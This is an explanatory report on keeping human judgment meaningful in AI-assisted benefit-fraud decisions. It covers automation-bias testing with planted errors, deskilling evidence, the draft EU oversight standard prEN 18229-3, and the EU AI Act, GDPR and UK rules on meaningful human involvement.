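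The parties should agree on the statistical method in advance, because it can change the result in a close case. A supplier who could choose the method after seeing the score would prefer the one that gave the better result. With 45 of 50 errors caught, a one-sided 95% limit, which gives only a plausible lower bound for the rate, is just above 80%. The 299-trial test for penalty notices also used a one-sided limit. The calculation assumes that each error is equally likely to be caught, independently of the others. If one officer caught 25 of 25 errors and another caught 20 of 25, the combined figure would hide a problem with the second officer.

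It is tempting to use the number of overrides as a simpler measure, on the theory that an officer who often disagrees must be thinking for herself. Suppose the office gives its officers a stern warning about automation bias and tests them before and after, each time with 50 planted errors and 450 sound outputs:

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors rejected (of 50) | 40 | 45 |
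| Sound outputs rejected (of 450) | 45 | 135 |
| Total overrides | 85 | 180 |
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 30% |

The officers now override more than twice as often and catch five more errors. But they also reject 90 more sound outputs. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell good outputs from bad ones from her general readiness to reject. A standard measure of the ability is

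d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. Before the warning, d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and afterwards it is 1.28 + 0.52 = 1.81. The officers have become more suspicious and somewhat worse at telling which outputs deserve suspicion.

More suspicion could still be worthwhile if missed errors do enough harm. Suppose each caught error prevents an undeserved penalty, each false alarm cancels a deserved one, and the office considers an undeserved penalty nine times as bad as cancelling a deserved one. The five additional catches would then offset 45 false alarms, but the warning led to 90 more, so it would have done more harm than good.

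In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, most professionals would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whether it was fair or generic. They overrode it so often, partly to choose applicants they personally preferred, that they earned no more than colleagues without AI. This would have looked like vigorous oversight to anyone who only counted overrides. A low count is just as ambiguous, since officers may agree with a system because it is usually right.

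A test should also resemble normal work. In the table, one output in ten is faulty, which keeps people alert. If the real rate is closer to one in a hundred, the office should plant errors at about that rate and run the test for longer. Two officers who together review 140 claims a day would see 1.4 planted errors a day, so reaching 50 would take 36 working days. The software must stop these files from producing real penalties, and the office should tell officers that it plants errors, but not when.

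A good test result may not last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who changed their decisions in response to a risk tool and then drifted back to their old habits. Officers might drift in either direction, so the office should repeat the test at intervals and after every significant update. A Dagstuhl working group on evaluation suggested also recording the overseers' knowledge, motivation and mental workload, and how the system performs with and without overseers. These measures can help explain why a hit rate has fallen.

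### Whether the skill survives

Even officers who exercise their judgment well at first may lose the skill it requires if the system does the reading for them. The most discussed evidence for this deskilling comes from medicine. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four colonoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. The centres then carried out some procedures with AI and some without, depending on the date.

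The researchers compared procedures done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result is more worrying because all 19 doctors were experienced.

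However, the study was observational and did not randomly assign doctors to months with or without AI, so other changes at the centres could have contributed. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and busier doctors may miss more adenomas. Even with AI help, doctors in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was below their earlier rate without it. Deskilling could explain part of this, but so could a heavier workload or a different mix of patients.

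*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) treats the Polish study as the most direct evidence of deskilling. It cites support from other fields, including an experiment in which people who had written essays with a language model continued to do worse when they later wrote without it. But it acknowledges that several of these findings come from preprints or are correlational, and calls the pattern "convergent rather than conclusive". Researchers could settle the question for colonoscopy by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, keeping their workloads equal, and then comparing how both groups perform without it.

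A 2014 study of airline pilots suggests which skills are most at risk. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a simulator with less automation than they were used to. Their hand-flying had mostly held up, but they had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position, planning the next steps and recognising instrument failures. If office work is similar, officers would still remember how to fill in the review screen long after they had lost the habit of asking what was odd about a file.

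How quickly people can relearn a skill also matters. Margondai and colleagues accept that people regain an old skill faster than they first learned it, but point out that a pilot in an emergency has no time to practise. A benefit office can usually postpone a penalty for a month while its officers retrain. But it will know they need retraining only if it measures their work without the system, because results with the system can hide a decline. In a study described by the MIT Media Lab, people's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points while a chatbot helped them. The researchers separately tested how well people did without help, since the gain might have disappeared with the chatbot.

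### Countermeasures

The best-tested measure is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. In an experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) compared ordinary AI advice and explanations with designs that force people to think, including this one. The forcing designs reduced over-reliance on the AI, and helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. As *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) notes, people preferred and trusted the designs that did not force them. An office that chose its screens by a satisfaction survey might therefore remove the most effective protection. Even with the score hidden, officers would still know that the system had flagged a claim, so the benefit office could also mix in some unflagged claims without telling officers which they are.

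Explanations are less reliable. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when using the explanation takes less effort than doing the task alone and people have a reason to check. The experiment with 2,784 people gives more direct support for making a flag as easy to reject as to confirm. Making people reflect on their own bias may also help. HRD reports that bias fell 13% when participants in the University of Washington experiment began with a test designed to reveal unconscious associations, though a drop of that size would leave most of the bias in place.

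Planted errors can train people as well as test them. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey found that people who experienced failures of a diagnostic aid during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues had some success getting people to report more rare targets by giving them short bursts of practice with common targets and feedback. They found that rarity mainly makes people less ready to report a target, so an office using such practice should also watch for false alarms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* proposes training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and ensuring that overrides never harm anyone's career. Experiments support the training, but the career protection, though reasonable, has not been comparably tested.

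The evidence for caseload limits is weak given how important they are. The aircraft experiment shows that competing tasks reduce monitoring, but it does not support a limit of exactly 70 claims a day. The office could randomly assign officers to limits of 50, 70 and 90 and compare their hits and false alarms on planted errors. If officers do no better at 50 than at 70, the extra money needed for the lower limit would do more good elsewhere.

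The evidence on deskilling supports regular practice without the system, but it is not clear how much people need. The office might withhold the score and the system's summary on 10% of reviews, or 14 of the 140 claims a day. If officers find fewer planted errors in these unaided reviews each quarter, they may be losing the skill. If they do better without the summary than with it, the summary is probably distracting them.

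Other measures are still proposals. Margondai and colleagues offer a theory of "autonomy surrender", in which people gradually give up their independence without noticing. Past a threshold, they find it hard to work alone again, and they may eventually come to prefer depending on the system. Margondai and colleagues propose a planned recovery period in which people take back the work before they take back responsibility for it. They state their central claims in testable form, but they expect the threshold to vary between people and fields, so an office can't use the theory to decide after how many hours or cases to schedule practice.

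Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, offer a more practical list of 119 measures, eight of which concern over-reliance and deskilling. One calls for an interface that discourages hasty approval, and another for a periodic review of how far people rely on the system as it changes or expands. Partners from research, policy and industry developed the list, and the team tried it out in training sessions in 2026. The sessions tested whether people could use the materials, but not what they learned or whether the measures improve decisions. Prégent and Grinbaum present the list as a set of options to adapt. To test one of the measures, such as removing the button that confirms a finding with a single click, an office could introduce it for a random half of its officers and plant errors in the findings that both halves review.

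## Judgment requirements in technical standards

The benefit office's specification binds only that office and its supplier. If the next town buys a different system, its officers may get a score and a summary but not the claimant's explanation. A technical standard can spread a clause more widely, because many suppliers build to the same text and auditors check systems against it. But the clause then has to suit a hospital or a bank as well, and rewording it to do so may make it less useful.

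A technical standard sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Most of the standards that matter for the EU's AI Act come from two private associations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart). Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in Britain. In 2021 the two associations set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, whose working groups draft the standards.

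### From a workshop finding to a clause

One officer recognised an honest mistake because the handwriting on a man's income forms had changed after his wife died. Suppose a workshop finds that other officers also rely on the original forms, and its organisers want every European supplier to keep the originals available.

Standards for the AI Act begin with a request from the European Commission, rather than with the usual proposal approved by national members. According to CEN and CENELEC's *Training for newly appointed TB Officers* (2026), the annex to a request lists every document to be written, and the committee can do little more than merge or split them, which it must justify. The organisers therefore can't ask for a new standard on judgment and have to get their finding into a document on the list. Human oversight is one of the ten areas for which the Commission has requested standards.

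Next, somebody has to take the finding to the working group. Experts join through their national standards body, so the claimants' adviser could apply, or persuade a current member to take it. Workshops already feed into this process. The European Trade Union Confederation's newsletter (ETUC, 2025) lists one meant to inform JTC 21's standard on risk management.

The finding then has to become more general. BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the oversight standard "is not specific to any particular sector", and a requirement about income forms would be of no use to a hospital. A general version might be "The system shall give the person who oversees it access to the documents from which it derived an output." That would keep the handwriting available, but a supplier could comply by putting a link to the documents four menus down, whereas the office's own specification put the form on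 the opening screen.

Members of the working group comment on each draft, an editor proposes answers, and anyone unhappy with an answer can ask the group to reconsider it. The deadlines are short. National experts had from 12 November to 10 December 2024 to comment on an early version, according to *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024), a notice from StandICT.eu, an EU programme that funds experts. For a later version, a volunteer with a full-time job would have had to review the editor's answers over Christmas. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the answers came out in December and that requests for reconsideration closed on 4 January.

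The committee also reorganised the text, so anyone following a single clause on oversight would have had to look for it under three titles. In February 2026, oversight shared Part 1 of the "AI trustworthiness framework" with logging and transparency. In March, the Serbian standards body's project page, *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (ISS, 2026), listed a separate Part 3 on transparency and oversight. By August, Part 3 covered oversight alone.

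When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment through a national body. The oversight draft is prEN 18229-3, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October (DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). A useful comment names the clause, gives a reason and proposes new wording, because the editor cannot insert a general remark such as "Officers need context" into the standard.

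The national members also vote on the draft during the enquiry. In the normal CEN and CENELEC procedure, they vote again on the revised text, in the Formal Vote, before it is ratified and published. One draft, prEN 18286 on quality management for AI providers, failed its enquiry early in 2026 because too few members supported it and those members represented too small a share of the population. It drew 1,288 comments, and the working group set aside five days in London to discuss disputed answers to them.

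In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened this procedure for the AI standards, which were running late. These standards now skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry result is positive. CEN and CENELEC say that the committee will start work on the next version immediately after publication and address the enquiry comments there. They also asked for a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

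If the national members approve the oversight draft, the proposal about original documents must wait for the second edition, however good it is. If they reject the draft, the working group has to deal with the objections first, as it did with prEN 18286. Someone who wants the clause in the first edition therefore has a reason to hope the draft fails. However, CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and suppliers would also suffer from having no standard to build to. DIN's page gives the deadline for the oversight draft but no result, so it is unclear how the comments will be handled.

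### The presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to give technical detail to a law. The last step is for the Commission to cite it in the EU's Official Journal. This creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a provider that follows the standard counts as meeting the legal requirements it covers, unless shown otherwise. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission writes that such providers are "automatically deemed compliant". In its public guidance, it explains more precisely that the burden of disproving conformity shifts to the authorities.

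Without a cited standard, the supplier of the benefit system has to convince a regulator that its oversight features are good enough. With one, the supplier can show that it followed each clause, and the regulator has to explain why that was insufficient. Providers may comply in some other way, but most will probably follow the standard because it is easier. A standard's omissions therefore matter as much as its requirements. If no clause mentions the evidence a person needs, a supplier that leaves the claimant's explanation off the screen will be hard to challenge.

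The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and an annex matches the standard's clauses to articles of the law. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2 December 2026), the first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal was the quality management standard that had failed its enquiry earlier in the year. That standard gives a presumption for Article 17, on quality management, so a supplier that follows it still has to show separately that people can oversee its system.

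Before citing a standard, the Commission reviews it against a checklist. Requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests should be reproducible, which favours a testable judgment requirement over a phrase like "appropriate human judgment". But requirements should also concern a product's design and properties, not an economic operator's competence or resources. The clause about original documents fits because it describes the product. The limit of 70 claims a day for each officer would be much harder to include because it concerns the office's staffing.

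Some people who support worker participation in standards would also keep the caseload limit out of the standard, because it is a working condition as well as a protection for claimants. *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, by the EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, workers and civil society, says that standards must not regulate working conditions or interfere with collective bargaining. On that view, the officers' union should negotiate the limit with the office.

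### The draft standard on human oversight

According to BSI, prEN 18229-3 contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. DIN sells the draft from 105.20 euros and publishes its contents list for free. The headings show which subjects the committee thought needed a clause, but not whether a clause uses "shall" or "should" or what numbers it sets, so any reading based on them is provisional.

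The DIN list starts with risk management. The headings cover identifying risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", choosing measures, cases where real-time human intervention is not technically possible, and overload. The reaction timeframe is presumably the time a person has to step in before harm occurs. Suppose the benefit system proposes a penalty at 14:00 and sends the notice at midnight, ten hours later. The officer leaves at 17:00 and needs six minutes for each claim, so if 30 other claims are ahead of this one in her queue, the notice goes out before she opens the file. The clause would need to define the timeframe by her available working time rather than by elapsed time.

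Starting from risk also affects which reasons for oversight fit into the standard. A wrong penalty is easy to treat as a risk to reduce, but the claimant's right to individual consideration does not depend on the size of the risk and has no obvious place under these headings.

The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories:

- **Retrospective review.** An officer might check a sample of last week's penalties.
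- **Alert-triggered intervention.** The system might call an officer when the payroll entries and the form give different dates of birth.
- **Continuous monitoring.** A supervisor might watch the number of penalties and stop the system if it suddenly doubled.

In these examples, the system goes ahead unless a person steps in. Under the office's own specification, by contrast, the system cannot send a penalty notice until an officer has signed a finding. An alert could also hold a case until somebody responds, but the heading does not show whether the draft requires that.

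Two headings deal with automation bias, one with awareness of it and the other with testing for it. The second matters because it could lead providers to apply the findings about planted errors in ordinary product testing. Judging by the page numbers, the clause on testing is less than a page long. To design a usable test, a provider must also decide whom to test, which is difficult because people who check 20 claims in a quiet laboratory may do much better than officers who check 70 a day.

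*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) distinguishes standards that prescribe a process from standards that set an outcome. Process standards are easier to verify but can lead to box-ticking. Outcome standards let companies choose their methods but may be hard for auditors to check. A standard cannot set the outcome of a judgment without deciding the case, but it could set a minimum rate for catching planted errors. The clause on automation bias would then be one of the few in the draft that might measure how people use the powers it gives them.

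The four headings for those powers are disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. They closely follow the wording of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces. In the benefit office, an officer disregards a flag if she decides the case without using it. She overrides the system if she replaces its proposed finding with her own, and reverses it if she cancels a penalty that has already gone out. A safe state transition stops the whole system without causing new harm. For a robot arm, that usually means standing still. A benefit system has no obvious safe state, because stopping it would also stop payments to people nobody suspects.

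A tester can check all four functions, and an office should not buy a system without them. They give an officer the power to intervene, but the officer can go years without using it. Judging by its headings, most of the draft appears to cover this power and the conditions for using it, such as understanding an output and having time to react.

### Remote biometric identification

The draft seems to go further for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by matching faces from a station camera against a list of wanted people. The AI Act generally requires two people to confirm such a match separately before anyone acts on it. The draft has headings on technically preventing unreviewed identification outputs, on "manual reviewer independence mechanisms", and on the reviewers' competency. If the text does what the first heading suggests, the system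 cannot pass on a match until people have reviewed it, so the design assigns the decision to them.

Independence matters here because a second reviewer adds little if she copies the first. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both confirm 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and copies it half the time, the figure rises to 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%. Separate screens would prevent copying, but the mistakes would still not be fully independent, because both reviewers can misread the same blurred picture.

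The decision that the draft reserves for people here is only partly a judgment. Reviewers predict whether two pictures show the same person, and they exercise judgment mainly in deciding how sure they must be before the police stop someone. Deciding whether the warehouse worker hid her income on purpose involves more weighing of considerations, yet the corresponding headings for other systems mention no ban on unreviewed outputs.

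### One requirement in the draft's terms

The benefit office's central clause blocks a penalty notice until an officer has recorded a finding of deliberate concealment and the reasons for it. The table matches this clause and its supporting conditions with the nearest headings in the draft. The last column is based only on the headings, so the full text may preserve more.

| Part of the requirement | Nearest heading in the draft | What seems to be lost |
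|---|---|---|
| Question: did she conceal income deliberately? | Identification of risk scenarios | The question becomes a risk of wrong penalties, which better scoring could also reduce |
| Person: a trained fraud assessor | Training material for designated persons | The training and standing that this decision needs |
| Evidence: the form and the claimant's explanation | Output interpretation support | Documents that help her judge the case but do not explain the score |
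| Time: at most 70 claims a day | Reaction timeframe; overload and conflict | The number |
| Point in the process: before the notice goes out | The three categories of measures | The rule that the system waits |
| Powers: cancel the penalty | Disregard, override, reverse | Perhaps nothing, though she may need a supervisor's consent |
| Record: the finding and reasons in each case | Technical documentation | The reasons a tribunal would want to read |
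| Test: no notice without a finding; planted errors | Testing for automation bias | The test of the block itself |

Some of the missing conditions may reappear elsewhere. When oversight was still in Part 1, VDE, a German engineering association, wrote that the standard would cover the information in a system's instructions for use, including competency requirements for the people who oversee the system. The draft also has a section on measures the deployer carries out, with a heading on the limits of the risk that can remain. A supplier could therefore write the 70-claim limit into its instructions. But the supplier would choose the number, and it sells more systems if it promises that each office needs fewer officers.

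Suppose a system sends fraud penalties every night without a human making a finding. An officer reviews a sample once a week and can reverse any penalty. The system raises an alert when dates of birth differ, and a supervisor can stop it. The supplier could point to a feature under each of the general headings on measures and functions, but the system fails the first test in the office's specification because it sends notices without findings.

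A comment in a future enquiry could use the headings on biometric identification as a model. It could propose that a system also withhold any output that would penalise a person until somebody has reviewed it. The committee might fairly answer that the AI Act singles out biometric identification and that a standard cannot extend the rule to welfare fraud.

### International guidance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are preparing their own document on the subject, ISO/IEC 42105. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) gives its title and a comment deadline of 16 February 2026. ETUC's newsletter describes it as guidance on human control and monitoring and reports that the final ballot ran to 19 February. It was still in its final stages in June. Because it is guidance, an office could not fail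 a product for departing from it, even after publication, unless a contract made the advice a requirement.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 deals with controllability, meaning whether someone outside a system can change what it is doing. The contents list of the ISO/IEC draft includes the criteria, process, effects and side effects of moving a system from one state to another. In the benefit office, a supervisor might move the system from "active" to "paused" so that it sends no more notices. As a side effect, flags already in the queue might lapse at their 20-day limit. A designer needs to work this out in advance, but none of it concerns the question an officer should decide.

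Judging by their titles and headings, neither document covers the organisation's side in detail, but ISO and IEC may fill this gap. The Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS) records that the preliminary project behind ISO/IEC 42105 stayed open to prepare a proposal on the governance and management of oversight. ETUC's newsletter also lists a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 25880, with requirements for how organisations implement human-machine teams. A limit on caseloads would fit better in a standard for organisations than in a product standard. However, international standards do not automatically suit the AI Act. The Commission rejected an existing ISO standard for AI management systems as a basis for its quality management rules because risk has a different meaning in the standard than in the Act.

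*A Framework for Human Decision-Making* (2024), a white paper from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), covers the lifecycle of autonomous and intelligent systems, especially in defence. It is meant to help people identify the technical considerations behind legal duties, discuss ethical questions, and determine who is responsible throughout that lifecycle. The AutoPractices toolkit took its nine lifecycle stages from this framework. For the benefit office, working through the stages would reveal decisions that a standard about live operation might miss, such as who chose the past cases used to train the system to recognise fraud.

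The white paper is not binding, even though it comes from a standards body. National authorities also publish advice. For example, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical recommendations until the harmonised standards are ready. If a supplier claims in a tender that its product "follows international standards on human oversight", the buyer should ask for the document's number and the clauses that use "shall". A supplier relying on a white paper or guidance document may have little to list. The introduction to the European draft has a section on verbal forms that should explain which sentences are binding.

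### Who writes the standards

*Inclusive AI governance* (2023), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, examined these questions while the AI Act was still a proposal. It found that the proposal stated its requirements in vague terms, such as an "appropriate level of accuracy", and apparently relied on standards to make them precise. Most experts in JTC 21's working groups were company employees who attended as national delegates. Civil society groups struggled with the time required, the complexity of the process and the dominance of industry. The institute interviewed only a few people, partly because the names of the committee's experts were generally not public, and it called its findings inconclusive.

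Some of this has changed. JTC 21 has had a task group on inclusiveness since January 2023, which the trade union confederation ETUC leads and the consumer organisation ANEC now co-chairs. ANEC has experts in every working group, and an association of small businesses leads the group responsible for risk and quality management. CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* describes how an ETUC task force met in June 2025 to review two drafts and sent the committee joint comments. The EU funds part of this work through annual operating grants, which average 1.37 million euros for ANEC and 366,000 for ETUC but have to cover all standards, not only those on AI.

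Citing a survey, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. According to ETUC's newsletter, 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered it, and the sample may not be representative. The smallest possible majority of those 146 is 74 people, who would be only 38% of the committee if everyone who did not answer worked in industry. "Independent" experts may also have corporate clients. A headcount doesn't measure influence either, because an employee whose company pays for two days a week on standards can do far more than a volunteer.

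Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and open up minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman began an inquiry in September 2025. The Commission replied that the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct also bars participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information that isn't in the official minutes.

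The Commission opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups to the committee. Those rules require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that build AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. This is a good reason to let interested companies take part, but it doesn't justify concealing who they are. The Commission's only comment on disclosing the committee's composition was that somebody would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* already names three EU-funded experts who worked on the oversight draft, so disclosure is feasible at least for publicly funded experts.

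In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for a meeting. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards, but has not decided whether this extends to minutes and lists of participants. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, she asked the Commission to take action on the standards organisations. Minutes and lists of participants could show the benefit office whether a supplier of fraud-detection software had argued against a clause on human review.

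### Whether a committee may settle questions of rights

A more basic objection, which better records would not answer, is that a standards committee has no authority to decide what people are owed. If a standard accepts retrospective review for fraud penalties, some claimants will suffer an undeserved penalty before anyone corrects it. Engineers have no special authority to decide whether an office may treat people that way, even if the choice between categories of measures looks technical. Schiff argues that delegating such questions shifts responsibility from legislators, who answer to the public, to bodies that are relatively opaque and sometimes captured by industry.

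People outside the committees share the worry. Nala's *Updates from our AI in recruitment and employment workshop series* quotes an anonymous comment that relying on standards could mean "displacing value-laden decisions with technocratic decisions". Some workshop participants opposed special standards for AI in hiring and management because writing them would require ethical judgments that they thought standards bodies should not make.

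Defenders of the process can reply that anyone may comment in the enquiry and that the EU funds organisations to speak for workers and consumers. The Commission reviews each standard before citing it, and afterwards the European Parliament or a member state can object formally. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges that if no standard settles a question the law leaves open, individual companies generally settle it. That may be worse, because a supplier's product team is less open than a committee that includes a trade unionist and a consumer advocate.

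This reply has some force, but it is better evidence that people can be heard than that they can decide. Only the national members vote, so ETUC and ANEC have to persuade them. Under the October 2025 decision, even a persuasive comment on an approved draft cannot affect the standard until its next edition. A claimant is unlikely to know that the enquiry exists. Whoever makes a formal objection has to show that the standard does not fully satisfy the law, which is harder when the law is vague.

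The objection is weakest on questions that depend on the committee's expertise, such as how to test that an override works through every route, and strongest on who is entitled to a human decision. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested that the Commission write its own "common specifications" for rights that standards fail to protect, as the AI Act allows. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

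Legislators and the standards committee can divide the work as they did for biometric identification. Legislators decided that people must confirm a match, and the committee had to work out how a system can block unreviewed matches and keep the reviewers independent. If legislators also required people to confirm fraud penalties, the committee could reuse much of the text on biometric identification.

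## Judgment requirements in law and organisational governance

Legislators who want a person to confirm every fraud penalty must also decide how much to require of that person. The law could require only her presence, meaning that she signs each penalty; the power to intervene, meaning that she can cancel a penalty if she sees a reason to; or judgment, meaning that she weighs the claimant's case before the penalty is issued. An officer can meet either of the first two requirements without weighing any case, for example by pasting the same reasons into every file or by having a cancel button she never presses.

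### The EU AI Act

The AI Act mostly requires that people have the power to intervene. It treats the benefit office's system as high-risk because a public authority uses it to decide whether people keep a benefit. Article 14 obliges the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In the European Commission's consolidated text, the overseers must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article doesn't require an overseer to do any of these things. A system that sends penalties overnight and lets an officer cancel them in the morning might therefore comply, if the provider can argue that the arrangement suits the risk.

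The provision on automation bias works the same way. The provider must enable overseers "to remain aware" that they may rely on the system too much. A provider could argue that an on-screen warning is enough, although a warning made no visible difference in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a specific human act only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities can be exempt from this rule if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely to detain someone because of a match.

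The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. The benefit office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. An officer who has never studied a fraud case would fail the first two conditions, and one who needs a manager's consent to cancel a penalty would arguably fail the third. The article does not define support. It most naturally means time to read the file, because competence, training and authority achieve little without it. But an office with two officers and 500 flags a day could say that it supports them with a manual and a helpline.

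Another paragraph requires the office to use the system according to its instructions, which could set a numerical limit. If the provider writes in them that an officer can review at most 70 claims a day, an office that assigns each officer 200 breaks the law. Article 26 preserves the office's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing" the oversight measures in the instructions. On a natural reading, the office may meet the limit by hiring more officers or flagging fewer claims, but it may not ignore the limit.

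Before first using the system, a public body must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, the assessment covers the groups likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm to them, how the office will implement human oversight, and what it will do if harm occurs. The office sends the result to the market surveillance authority, but it does not need the authority's approval or have to show that its oversight works. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is a minimum, so national authorities may examine public-sector systems more rigorously. On that reading, a country could require its benefit offices to test whether their officers catch planted errors before the system is deployed.

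None of these three articles applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for benefits, credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A public office that installed its system in November 2027 and left the design unchanged would therefore have more than two and a half extra years to comply.

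The Omnibus also weakened the general duty to make sure that staff understand AI to a duty to support their learning. It left the competence requirement in Article 26 unchanged and added that article to the list of subjects on which the Commission must issue guidelines. Those guidelines would be a good place to specify that support includes time.

### When a score is already the decision

EU data protection law regulates decisions rather than systems. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a benefit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person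 can at least give their own view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities issued in 2017, an office can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having somebody sign every penalty. A decision still counts as solely automated unless the human involvement is meaningful rather than a token review.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed another loophole by ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either of them, because the agency would have made no decision and the bank did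 not know how the score was calculated.

The ruling matters to a benefit office because the Court looked at what determined the outcome, regardless of who signed the decision. If officers confirm nearly every flag, the woman could argue that the system decided her case when it gave her a score of 0.83. She might lose, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas the office runs its own system, and the Court did not say how much reliance counts as strong.

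Before anyone sues, the office could measure how much its officers rely on the score. It might give each of 100 test files to two officers, showing one a score of 0.83 and the other 0.30. If the officers who saw the high score found concealment in 70 files and the others in 30, the difference of 40 would come mostly from the score. The office would then struggle to claim that its officers make the decisions. A difference of only two or three would be better evidence of human judgment than a signature.

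In February 2025, as Rijo reports, the Court also ruled that an organisation must explain to people the procedure and principles it actually applied in such decisions. If the organisation considers these a trade secret, it must submit that claim to an authority or a court and cannot simply refuse to answer.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom inherited Article 22 but has replaced it. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has defined a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The same definition applies to the police and appears in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act.

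In March, the data protection regulator, the ICO, published a draft explanation of the test, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the person should review each decision before it takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. They should have the discretion and authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and take into account the data and factors behind the decision. The organisation should record their part in it. Someone who only designed the system does not count as involved in the decision.

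This draft comes closer than the AI Act to requiring a judgment. An officer who never opens the claimant's explanation has not taken the relevant factors into account, whatever powers she has. However, an organisation that fails the test does not necessarily break the law. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* notes that the ICO describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An office whose officers rubber-stamp every flag would generally have to tell claimants about the automated decision, hear their side, and provide a human review if they ask for one. Stricter limits apply if the office uses sensitive data, such as health records. Claimants who know how to ask would then be the most likely to get a careful review, which is the unevenness Binns warned about.

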